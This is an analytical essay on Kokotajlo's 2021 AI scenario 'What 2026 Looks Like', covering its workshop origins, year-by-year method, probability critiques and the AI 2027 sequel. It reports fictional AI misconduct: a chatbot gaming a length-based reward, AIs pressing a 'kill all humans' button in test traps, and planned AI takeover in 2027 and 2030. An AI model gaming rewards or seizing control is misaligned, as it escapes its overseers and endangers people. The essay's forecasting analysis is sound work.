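# Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021): its origins, method and unwritten ending

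## How did "What 2026 Looks Like" come to be written, and what does it say?

*What 2026 looks like* is a story about the future of artificial intelligence, told year by year from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site where people had argued about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade, and on its sister site for researchers, the Alignment Forum. The story has dates and figures but no characters and hardly any plot. Kokotajlo meant to continue it past 2026 but never published the rest. His later scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), written with several co-authors, is much better known. It takes a similar story through to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

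In 2021 Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London organisation of about ten full-time staff that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, above all from conflicts involving advanced AI. CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* lists him as one of six additions to its research team in 2020. Before that he had been a philosophy PhD student and then an employee of AI Impacts, a small group that gathers evidence on how AI may develop. Two of the posts he wrote in his first year at CLR bear on the story. One argued that the date to worry about comes before AI takeover itself, in which AI systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes. The other was about persuasion tools, software that changes people's minds at scale. CLR's plans for 2021 listed a related problem, a breakdown in society's ability to reason together, as one its researchers might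 take up.

The post appeared in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its readers knew GPT-3, a 2020 language model that predicted text. A user typed an opening and the model continued it, often for several fluent paragraphs. With some trial and error, users could get it to produce a news story, a passable answer to a question or a short piece of code. It also often made up facts, and on its own it could not search the web or do anything except write. OpenAI gave outsiders access through a programming interface with a waiting list, so many people knew GPT-3 only from screenshots.

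### The workshop and the stories before it

Kokotajlo complained in the post that most serious conversation about the future of AI was highly abstract. People discussed economic growth rates, whether one AI project or many would lead, and the speed of takeoff (the period when AI progress accelerates sharply, largely because AI does the research). A few had written stories instead. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI early in 2021, had published some that Kokotajlo called "tales of doom". In one from 2019, society hands more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer towards anything else.

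Andrew Critch added more stories on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In them, humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person or machine brings it about. Under pressure to keep up with one another, companies automate completely, trade among themselves and form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. One reader asked at what point a firm whose AI did serve its shareholders would start to use its resources against their interests. A story invites that kind of question, and the more specific it is, the easier the question is to settle. Kokotajlo thought Christiano's stories were close to what he wanted, but said they gave no dates or durations, "or any numbers at all really".

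Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had already asked for a year-by-year trajectory for AI. He did so near the end of a long podcast conversation with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, which the Future of Life Institute (2020) released in April of that year. Shlegeris wanted someone to state world GDP in every year up to an "insane intelligence explosion" and describe what the world was like in each. He said he did not know how to write a consistent trajectory himself, except for one with a ridiculously fast takeoff.

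This was awkward to admit because earlier in the same conversation he had put roughly 70% on a gradual takeoff, by which he meant that the world goes insane before AI reaches human level. He therefore could not write down the future he thought more likely. Shah liked the proposal but said he could not do it either, because he did not know economics. Kokotajlo quoted the request near the top of his post.

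John Salvatier had the idea of gathering people to write vignettes, which are short, concrete, dated stories of how AI development might go, written so that others can criticise their realism. A trial "Vignettes Day" took place some months before the main event. On 15 June, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited readers to a larger session, which he ran with Katja Grace of AI Impacts on Friday 25 and Saturday 26 June. It was held in LessWrong's virtual meeting space from ten in the morning until about four, California time. AI Impacts' *Vignettes Workshop*, the version of the announcement on LessWrong, suggested coming on the Friday if this counted as work and on the Saturday if it counted as play. Kokotajlo took part as work, with the support of his employer, CLR.

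Participants wrote a plausible future history, read one another's and criticised the implausible parts, then revised their own and repeated the process. The announcement gave a sample objection: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, since the aim was to write down whatever views they had and improve them. Anyone who did not want to write could come just to criticise.

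AI Impacts continued the project afterwards. In its *AI Vignettes Project* page (October 2021), the group said writers should revise until objections about realism subside. It mainly hoped to check whether abstract views about AI had any plausible concrete version, and it applied this test to both proposals for a safe outcome and stories of extinction. AI Impacts' public collection, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, included the finished and half-finished vignettes alongside mainstream science fiction. CLR also wanted a stock of vignettes for its own strategy discussions.

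Kokotajlo wrote the story year by year, starting with a history of 2022 and taking each year as given when he wrote the next. He wrote the first half at the workshop. The second half was harder, and he wrote it over the following weeks, showing drafts to others for comment. He then posted the years up to 2026 because he wanted feedback before attempting 2027. A comment of 26 August 2021 added some side predictions about robots, cars and space. CLR lists the story among its research publications.

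The post originally had a subtitle, "Daniel's median future". Kokotajlo removed it that October, but the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *What 2026 looks like* (2021), still has the words in its web address. "Median" was never a good fit, because a median is the middle value of a range, which makes sense for the year in which something will happen but very little sense for a narrative with several hundred details. In the post itself, Kokotajlo claimed only that he knew of no other trajectory in similar detail that struck him as clearly more plausible. He admitted that he had made a lot up, and that at many points he had kept something that looked implausible because he could think of nothing better. He later told Clara Collier in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that each year was his best guess at a plausible continuation,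 and that he was never confident that every single thing in it would happen.

### The story, year by year

In the scenario, GPT-3 becomes obsolete in 2022. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models of about the same size trained on images and video as well as text. The companies then fine-tune these models, training them further for particular jobs such as answering questions or holding a conversation. People pay for the chatbots because they are fun to talk to, but intellectuals find them shallow, and they are of little use for anything important. Programmers also start to build what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, programs that combine many calls to a language model into one larger system. In his example, a user asks for a USB stick, and one part of the program passes the request to a "smart buyer" component that searches, compares prices and reviews, and pays. In 2022 this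 is still mostly an aspiration. When Collier asked about the word "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo said the concept was basically the same as what people now call agent frameworks.

The biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns. (GPT-3 had 175 billion.) Training one takes a year, hundreds of millions of dollars and a significant fraction of Nvidia's chip output, and sales recover the money within a year or so. The hype is "insane". Venture capital floods into start-ups whose products mostly do not work, and commentators write bitter essays about whether the models have common sense. Self-driving cars and delivery drones seem no closer. People who worry about AI risk now have shorter timelines, meaning they think very capable AI is more likely to arrive soon. Almost half of them expect a point of no return by 2030, after which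 people can no longer change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. They begin a big project to automate interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, because examining neurons by hand is tedious and takes too long.

There is a lull in 2024. The largest training run stays at around 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and companies refine the models they have instead of training substantially bigger ones. Some of the apps that failed the year before start to work, but the hype fades, partly because the public has come to picture the typical chatbot enthusiast as a lonely man in a basement who thinks his only friend is conscious. New factories ease the chip shortage while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. The models are still not very good at pursuing a goal. A single answer is like a snap judgement, and when a bureaucracy has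 the model write notes to itself and continue from them, the model tends to drift off topic and end in gibberish. The models also don't deceive anyone cleverly, so no incident serves as a warning. A chatbot whose reward depends on the length of its conversations stalls so blatantly that its makers notice and change the reward.

In the story, the main problem of 2024 is propaganda. Russia and others use language models to produce much more of it for the same money. Marketers had long tested two headlines to see which drew more clicks, and political campaigns now fine-tune models on polling data, rewarding content that moves readers towards a given opinion. Newsfeeds steer users away from saying things that the platform would have to censor. Chatbots used to change the subject when politics came up, but now they are rewarded partly for persuading people to adopt "better" views. The Chinese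 government does all this more enthusiastically.

In the scenario's 2025, AI reaches the level of human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and make and break alliances. Developers achieve this by taking a large pretrained model, making it one component of a "bureaucracy" whose other parts are also neural networks, and training the whole system by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success at a task. To keep the system from learning only how to beat other AIs, they build a website where people can play against it, and a million gamers do. Larger models no longer generate excitement, and the clever work goes into making models run for longer, in better bureaucracies, before they answer. The models now have "trillions" of parameters, an odd jump from 2024, when none was much bigger than half a trillion. Training a giant model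 takes a tenth of the computation it needed in 2020, and computation costs a tenth as much, so a training run that would have cost a billion dollars then now costs ten million.

In the same year, alignment researchers start asking the models whether they are aligned and whether bigger versions would kill everyone. They also set traps in which an AI appears able to gain by treachery, and some of the AIs press a button marked "kill all humans". The media make a fuss, but nothing comes of it, because researchers can just as easily contrive situations in which the same systems refuse to press the button, or explain that Islam is true. The results are so sensitive to the set-up that anyone can find support for any conclusion.

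The AI assistant finally arrives in 2026. The technology from Diplomacy combines the general knowledge of language models with the goal-directedness of game-playing AI, and developers train bigger models on more games. One product is a companion that plays video games with its owner and chats sensibly about them; others do paid work. The stock market goes wild and chips run short again. World growth has not accelerated, but the story gives no GDP figure for any year, so it offers little else on Shlegeris's question. Propaganda has improved faster than people expected, and the internet has split into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. The necessary models are expensive to build, so small firms rent them from a giant such as Google and accept its censorship. Mormons set up a "Christian Coalition" alternative with its own email,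 social network and payment system, all buggy and years behind. Western politicians are themselves products of this propaganda environment, and their governments get very little done.

The story closes with what Kokotajlo called "chatbot class consciousness", which he told Collier was a joking reference to the Marxist idea of a class that comes to understand its own position. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, mostly for errands, and millions of times a day somebody asks one about its feelings. Training penalizes ignorance and inconsistency, because both make for embarrassing conversations, so each chatbot settles into a stable account of itself. The accurate-sounding answer, that neural networks have no feelings, loses out because it bores people. Instead, chatbots, at least those of the Western left, talk of pain and pleasure, an unjust system and a future in which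 humans and AIs live together in luxury. When companies try to forbid this, users get round the ban with euphemisms, and the companies settle for a disclaimer with links to the scientific debate. Kokotajlo left open whether the chatbots believe any of it or have desires that they keep quiet about, and if anyone in his 2026 knows the answer, they cannot convince the others.

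## How does the year-by-year method work, and what can it show?

The one rule of Kokotajlo's method is that the writer treats each year as settled once it is described, then asks what would most plausibly follow. The third year must follow from the first two together, and each later year from all the years before it. Probability theorists call this conditioning, which means judging how likely something is on the assumption that something else has happened.

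While writing *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo kept pressing himself on what would really happen next, and the exercise showed him how much he didn't know. Trends in the size and cost of AI models gave him what he later called the skeleton of the story. For much of the rest, he reasoned about what people would do next with technology they already had. He described the main chain of guesses to Collier. Once a model predicts text well, its makers will train it to generate text well, producing a chatbot. The chatbot can then write notes to itself while working out an answer. Once that works, programmers will have several models call one another and check each other's work. Each guess is modest if the previous one has come true. He thought he had been lucky to get the exact years right.

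### What the writing is for

Kokotajlo's first reason for working this way is that writing a possibility out in full tests it. A writer may find that each step towards a crazy-sounding idea makes sense, or that a respectable idea is incoherent and "you can't fix the plot holes". He also thinks that people who argue in abstractions, such as fast versus slow takeoff, often talk past each other, and that two people who have each written a story can see where they differ.

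His other reason is that real events unfold from past to future, whereas most writers know their ending and arrange events to reach it, whether to entertain or to win an argument. Writing forwards makes it harder to build in a conclusion, but someone who has spent years worrying about AI takeover already has at least one ending in mind and could still steer the story towards it.

Kokotajlo's own example of what the method can turn up is the passage on "chatbot class consciousness". Once his story had hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, he had to decide what the chatbots would end up saying about themselves. He said in a comment on 8 August 2021, two days after posting, and again to Collier in 2026, that he only thought of this question because writing the story led him to it. People debating what year human-level AI would arrive would hardly have thought of it, because it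 matters most when chatbots are popular but not yet very powerful. Kokotajlo now thinks his answer was partly wrong and relied too much on market forces, but it was still a good question to ask in 2021.

The method does not require rough calculations, though, so a writer can still miss questions. The story's 2026 has AI companions that play video games with their owners, but Kokotajlo had not thought to ask what this would cost. Most games are visual and many run in real time, so a model has to process a huge number of images. This is very expensive, and the feature would bring in little extra revenue. He told Collier he should have done more "napkin math".

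### The odds against a detailed story

The probability of the whole story is a product. Write P(2022) for the chance that 2022 goes as described, and P(2023 | 2022) for the chance that 2023 does so provided 2022 did. Then:

P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × P(2024 | 2022–2023) × P(2025 | 2022–2024) × P(2026 | 2022–2025)

Each year has less than a 100% chance of going as described, so each added year makes the whole scenario less likely. Suppose a writer gives each of five years a 70% chance of going broadly as described, given the years before it. The chance that all five do is then about 17%.

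That is by a loose standard, and the odds are far lower if every detail has to be right. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a story makes 50 claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, and that they are independent, so one claim failing doesn't change the odds of the others. The writer should expect about 40 to come true, with a roughly 95% chance that the count falls between 35 and 45. The chance that all 50 come true is 0.8 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 1 in 70,000. A story can therefore be almost certainly false as a whole and still mostly right, and finding ten errors in it doesn't show that its author judged badly.

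The claims in a real forecast are not independent. If the new models had disappointed in the story's 2023, the hype, the flood of venture capital and the sales that repay the cost of training would all have failed to appear. This dependence makes both a perfect score and a near-total failure more likely. It also makes a good result less impressive, since forty correct claims that all rest on one correct hunch about language models are closer to one success than to forty.

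Kokotajlo does not dispute this arithmetic. He wrote in the post that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, and he told Collier that a fleshed-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims.

### Why "median future" is a loose phrase

The post's discarded subtitle, "Daniel's median future", fits badly because a median requires an order, and whole histories have no single order. For example, there is no obvious way to rank a world with worse propaganda and scarcer chips against one with milder propaganda and a war over Taiwan. A writer could rank histories by one feature, such as the date when human-level AI arrives, and pick the middle one, but that story would be the median only for that feature.

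The method does not reliably find the most likely history either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that year one has a 60% chance of going A and a 40% chance of going B. After A, four sequels are equally likely, so each path through A has a probability of 15%. After B, one sequel has a 90% chance, so that path has a probability of 36%. A writer who always picks the most likely next year chooses A and ends up on a 15% path, even though the 36% path through B is more than twice as likely. Which path is most likely also depends on how finely the writer divides up the future. A writer who saw no difference worth recording between A's four sequels would count them as one path with a probability of 60%, which would then be the most likely.

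Always taking the most likely next step can also make a story too uneventful, as Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, explained to the podcast host Filan in August 2026 in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If something "super crazy" has a 3% chance of happening each month, then in any given month it most likely won't happen. A writer who always picks the most likely step will therefore produce sixty quiet months over five years, even though the chance of at least one crazy event in that time is about 84%. Lifland called such a story "a bit degenerate" and suspected that *AI 2027* had erred in this direction. He and his co-authors could have included more crazy events, but each would have been very unlikely on its own and easy for critics to attack. He said they aimed for a story as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. That description fits the 2021 story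 better than "median" does.

### Detail persuades

The falling odds do harm partly because readers don't notice them. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave the standard statement of this problem in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (1981). They wrote that as a scenario gains detail, its probability can only fall, but "its representativeness and hence its apparent likelihood may increase". Representativeness here means how well an event fits someone's picture of a person or of how the world works.

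Their best-known example is Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable for her than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Even among graduate students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability, 85% made the same mistake.

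Professional forecasters did no better with world events. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported a test of 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

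Part of their explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and the higher conditional figure then raises their estimate of the pair. This is a problem for the year-by-year method, in which the writer makes a conditional judgement at every step. A reader who agrees that 2023 follows from 2022, and 2024 from 2023, can easily end up believing the whole scenario. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes reached by a chain of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, which is close to Lifland's worry about quiet months. But they accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, and Kokotajlo wants much the same from them.

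In a comment written after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo said that many readers seemed to have found his story about right without realising that it was heading for an AI takeover, even though they expected AI that powerful to be at least twenty years away. He concluded that they had not looked closely at what the story's AI systems could already do. He may be right, but Tversky and Kahneman would have predicted some agreement with any story whose steps are plausible.

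### Scores, science fiction and rival stories

One reader asked how anyone could apply a Brier score to the story, and Kokotajlo conceded on 8 August 2021 that it was too vague for that. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The 50 invented claims above would score 0.16 if 40 came true, while someone who gave every claim 50% would score 0.25.

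The story gives no probabilities for its events, and there is no agreed way to test many of its claims, such as that hype was "insane" or that an app has started to work. A few claims are precise, such as the size of the largest training run in 2024. But Kokotajlo told Collier that his predictions about chip factories, which sound concrete, were "insufficiently quantitative" for anyone to judge properly. Anyone scoring the story has to decide which sentences count as predictions and how much each one matters, so a sympathetic scorer and a hostile one can reach quite different totals.

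Collier also raised a complaint from readers of *AI 2027* who saw no reason to trust a science-fiction story. Parts of it had struck her the same way. Kokotajlo replied that he encourages everybody to do conventional forecasting, with bounded questions and numerical answers, and that a story is "a complement to it rather than a substitute". This is a fair answer as long as people keep the two apart. Forecasters can take a question from a story and estimate a numerical answer, but the story itself is a poor guide to how likely its events are.

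In the post, Kokotajlo replies in advance to critics who would use its errors, with hindsight, as evidence against his judgement. He asks them to produce a story of their own from 2021, and says he would "bow deeply in respect" if it was as detailed as his and more accurate. He is partly right. Counting errors is unfair to a story with 50 claims, which will contain more mistakes than a paragraph of cautious generalities. But this only tests who can write the better detailed story. Someone who had put good probabilities on ten clear questions in 2021 would have shown sound judgement without meeting the challenge. A critic who thinks forecasting at this level of detail is a waste of time also has no reason to try it.

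### How AI 2027 changed the procedure

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) kept the basic rule in their later scenario, *AI 2027*. They say they wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and did it again. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety and policy, joined them around the middle of that year. A second attempt lets writers avoid early choices that led nowhere plausible, but because they know how the first attempt ended, they write with somewhat more idea of where the story is heading than Kokotajlo recommended in 2021.

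They openly wrote one branch towards a goal. After finishing a first ending that goes badly, they wanted a more hopeful one that started from roughly the same premises. Lifland told Filan that they tried for a while to write a version in which people slow down for long enough to make AI safe even if the problem proves hard, but they could not make the necessary geopolitics realistic. They learned something from the attempt, even though they were writing backwards. In the published version, people get only a few extra months and things work out anyway.

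The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games about the arrival of very advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, says on its *About Us* page that a game takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Players have included congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They start from the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The authors chose this moment because it is the last one that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most games end with superintelligence, but some include an invasion of Taiwan and a few a world war. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote only one continuation of each year. Repeated games from the same start produce many, including some that no writer would have picked as the likeliest, although the players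 are only guessing at what real governments would do.

More than 100 people gave feedback on *AI 2027*, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens of technical experts. The authors also put numerical forecasts beside the text and published longer forecasts as supplements, which makes parts of the scenario much easier to check than the 2021 story.

All this detail made the scenario harder to change than an ordinary forecast, in which the authors could have changed one number. When they began, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median year for AI that could do all human work, but his median had moved later by the time they published. By then, 2027 was the year they thought most likely (their modal year), but their medians were somewhat later because they gave a good deal of probability to much later dates. Lifland said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of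 work.

The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success. Tversky and Kahneman had warned in 1981 that a good story is often less probable than a less satisfactory one. The AI Futures Project also added prizes to the old challenge to critics, offering $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Some people sent in scenarios, but Lifland told Filan that they "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped".

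## Which forecasts lay beneath the story, and what was to happen after 2026?

In the year before he posted the story, Kokotajlo wrote several essays about when advanced AI might arrive and which dates people should care about. He later collected some of them in a series, *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, and recommended the essays on the date of AI takeover and on GDP to readers with time for only two. In much of the story, he turns ideas from these essays into dated events, though he seldom says so. The only long-range AI forecast he names in the story is Ajeya Cotra's, which he used for the cost of computation. The other connections drawn here are inferences from how closely the ideas match.

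### The essays of 2020

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020), Kokotajlo argued that people planning a career in AI safety should plan around the point of no return, when they lose most of their power to reduce the risk. This could come years before an AI takeover. In one of his examples, a developer still keeps its superhuman AI confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe and rivals are about to release their own. In another, weaker AI systems earn so much money that politicians will not slow them down. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but has made politics so tribal that no government will listen to warnings.

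The story mentions a point of no return in its 2023 section, but Kokotajlo doesn't say whether his fictional world has passed it by the end of 2026. Its divided internet and paralysed Western governments closely resemble his persuasion example, so by his definition the people in the story may have lost their chance before any AI tries to seize power.

Later in 2020 he wrote a post on persuasion tools. He expected both the tools and people's defences to improve gradually, making societies somewhat worse at reasoning together. He gave only a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment. He also thought the tools would favour big ideologies, which have more money and more data to train them with, leaving fewer, stronger ones. The story follows this closely, as many small filter bubbles merge into a few huge ones and the Mormons' alternative internet falls behind for lack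 of money and talent. But the story is gloomier than the post, because its propaganda improves "surprisingly fast".

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), Kokotajlo argued against the common practice of using economic growth to date advanced AI. Paul Christiano, for example, defined a slow takeoff roughly as one in which world output doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one. Kokotajlo replied that AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace many workers, but it could still direct a political faction. Companies have to design products and build factories to speed up the whole economy, while a hostile AI might bring about a point of no return just by persuading powerful people to keep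 ignoring the few researchers who warn about it.

Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth only picked up strongly around 1850. Christiano disagreed, arguing that companies can turn AI into products much faster than they could with older technologies, so growth would speed up before much better systems arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but kept his view, though he took seriously Christiano's separate objection to the historical example.

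In the story, AI has not accelerated world growth by 2026, though the stock market is going wild. If Kokotajlo thought GDP was a poor guide to the dates that matter, that probably also explains why he quoted Shlegeris's request for yearly GDP figures but supplied none. His GDP essay had proposed judging a takeoff by other measures, such as whether small failures give people warning, how many projects are near the front and how many people are worried. The story includes much more about these than about GDP, including the lack of any warning incident in 2024.

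### Cotra's forecast and the price of computation

Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft of her forecast in 2020. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her starting point was a range of guesses, with probabilities attached, about how much computation this would take using only the ideas of 2020. She then estimated what a developer could afford in each later year:

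affordable computation = money spent × computation per dollar × gain from better algorithms

All three factors grow over time. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the chance that the requirement is no bigger than their product that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the median of Cotra's forecast at 2052.

Kokotajlo's main disagreement was with her starting point. Cotra's median for the requirement was roughly 10³⁵ arithmetic operations, about a trillion times what it took to train GPT-3. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (March 2021), part of an investigation that CLR had commissioned, he imagined that computers had magically become a trillion times faster in 2016 and asked what developers could have built by the end of 2020. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.)

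One of his answers was "OmegaStar", a game-playing network the size of a human brain. Its makers train it to play all 30,000 games in the Steam store and to predict the internet's text, images and video, then let billions of people chat and play with it. Another was a giant language model inside a bureaucracy, in which some calls to the model split a task into parts, others do the parts, and others combine the results. To check an article, for example, the system would pick out the factual claims, search for each one and compare the results.

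He gave a 90% chance that at least one such project would produce transformative AI, while Cotra's figures implied about 50%. He calculated that even an 80% chance would bring her median forward from around 2050 to around 2040.

Both designs reappear in the story on a much smaller scale. The Diplomacy player of 2025 combines a pretrained model with training on a game and play against many people, and the companion of 2026 chats while it plays. The story's largest training run up to 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, two billion times fewer than the thought experiment allows. Someone could agree that 10³⁵ operations would be plenty and still doubt that much weaker versions of the same designs would work by 2026. The thought experiment helps little with that question, so this part of the story is a further guess.

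For prices, Kokotajlo wrote in *What 2026 looks like* that he was "basically just using Ajeya's forecast". By the story's 2025, the tenfold saving from better methods multiplies the tenfold saving from cheaper computation:

$1 billion × 1/10 × 1/10 = $10 million

A tenfold fall over five years is a halving every 18 months. Together, the two falls halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every nine months.

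He differed from Cotra on two points. He thought he was projecting computation to get cheaper and algorithms to improve about 50% faster than she expected in the near term. If that means fitting seven and a half years of her progress into five, then at her pace each improvement would have cut costs by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 10, and the billion-dollar run would still cost around $46 million in 2025. He also expected companies to be a bit less willing to spend than she did, which has the opposite effect. The lull in the story's 2024 fits that expectation about spending. Cotra's work also influenced the size of the models in the story. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been looking at it when he extrapolated the growth of recent models to "trillions of parameters".

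### The unpublished 2027

Kokotajlo revealed the missing part in a review of his own post, added to the comments in about December 2022. He mentioned in the review how people had received ChatGPT, released on 30 November that year, and in a reply to a reader he compared his forecast with "the models of december 2022".

Kokotajlo said his median for AI timelines was "something like 2029" when he wrote the story. AI takeover began to look imminent as the story progressed, and it happens in his unfinished draft for 2027. AI takeoff also begins in that draft, though he had written little about it. He expected the singularity, when technology advances too fast for people to follow, by about 2028 or 2029. He pictured Dyson swarms, vast numbers of solar collectors orbiting the sun, by then.

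A writer can set an event in a story earlier than their median forecast for it without contradiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening before 2027, 18% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% thinly over the following decades. The median is 2029, because the running total passes 50% that year. But the most likely single year is 2027, so a writer who wants the most plausible date would choose it, despite thinking there is a 72% chance that the event will come later.

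Kokotajlo didn't say whether 2027 was the year he considered most likely in 2021, but his account suggests another reason for the gap between 2027 and his median of 2029. The median allowed for futures in which language models stalled. In the story, language models had not stalled by the end of 2026, so a forecast made at that point would be earlier than 2029.

Kokotajlo thought readers should have predicted the ending. He asked them to name any ability crucial for speeding up AI research, or for taking over, that his fictional AIs do not already show "at least in some weak but rapidly-strengthening form". He has a good case on takeover, because by 2026 the AIs in the story can bargain and betray as well as expert Diplomacy players, shift many people's political opinions, do paid work and explain how their makers trained them.

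His case is weaker on AI research. In the story's 2025, human experts still design the bureaucracies, and almost all the AIs' ideas about alignment are worthless. AI helps design chips, but the effect in 2024 is small, and the 2026 chapter doesn't show an AI inventing a better AI. Kokotajlo could answer that this ability was also present in weak form, but his test is very hard to fail, because almost any ability is present in weak form in a world where AI improves every year.

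One reader objected to the pace of Kokotajlo's forecast for the years after 2026. The reader expected human-level AI in the mid-2030s and the effects of a singularity only in the 2050s or 2060s, and was 99.9999% sure that Dyson swarms would not appear within eight years, because they would need "physics-breaking tech". Kokotajlo answered that they would break no known law of physics, and that self-replicating industry could start very small. He cited *Eternity in Six Hours*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg about taking Mercury apart for raw material. As he remembered it, they had calculated that this would take about 30 years if the machinery doubled every five years. He guessed that it might take six months if the machinery doubled every month, roughly as fast as grass.

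A commenter called weverka then pointed out that the plan delivers 10²⁴ watts to Mercury, far more than mirrors could focus there. One of the paper's authors replied that they had assumed solar panels and microwave beams, which are not subject to the limit on mirrors. But if all that power ended up as heat at Mercury's surface, the surface would have to reach more than 20,000°C to radiate it away, and any machinery there would melt. Kokotajlo accepted that this needed an answer, and the same author now preferred to mine asteroids in many places at once.

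The exchange gives good reason to doubt the fastest schedule for dismantling a planet. It has little bearing on a takeover in 2027, which would need no industry in space.

### Why the story stopped

When he posted the story, Kokotajlo said he was holding back the later years until he had feedback on the earlier ones. In the review he said he had found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about, so he had put the rest online first and never got around to finishing. In an April 2025 introduction to *AI 2027*, which Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he had meant to continue to human-level AI and beyond but "chickened out". He didn't say why, but it may just have been the difficulty he had already described.

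Scott Alexander gave a different reason for the delay in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the story appeared, and he was less free to speculate in public while he worked there. He left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which took up the sequel. His job may well explain part of the delay, but it can't explain why he published nothing more in the year before OpenAI hired him. It may have kept him from writing the full chapter, but while still an employee he wrote in his review, in the public comments, that the story was heading for AI takeover in 2027.

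### The sequel and Kokotajlo's later timelines

*AI 2027* starts again from the world of 2025 instead of continuing the 2021 story, and it puts AI research, the weak point of the earlier story, at the centre. In early 2026 a fictional American company called OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, and by January 2027 three times as fast. Each new system helps to build the next. AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. *AI 2027* warns that events after 2026 are much harder to predict. The step from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything takes up most of 2027 in the scenario, which says this step could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower.

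The order of events also changed. In the 2021 draft, AI takes over in the same year takeoff begins, and the singularity follows. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes before the takeover. In Alexander's summary, AI automates most of the economy by about 2029, and a misaligned AI moves against humans perhaps as early as 2030, once it can survive without them. By Kokotajlo's 2020 definition, the point of no return would probably come well before that open attack.

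The sequel has a second ending, in which people succeed in aligning the AI. Power then passes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch, an arrangement Alexander called "technofeudalism". Kokotajlo mentioned no such alternative for the 2021 scenario in his review.

Kokotajlo's dates have moved several times since he began work on the sequel, but they refer to different milestones and so are not strictly comparable. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, went from 2027 to 2028 between the summer of 2024 and April 2025. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that September, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he argued that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2029.

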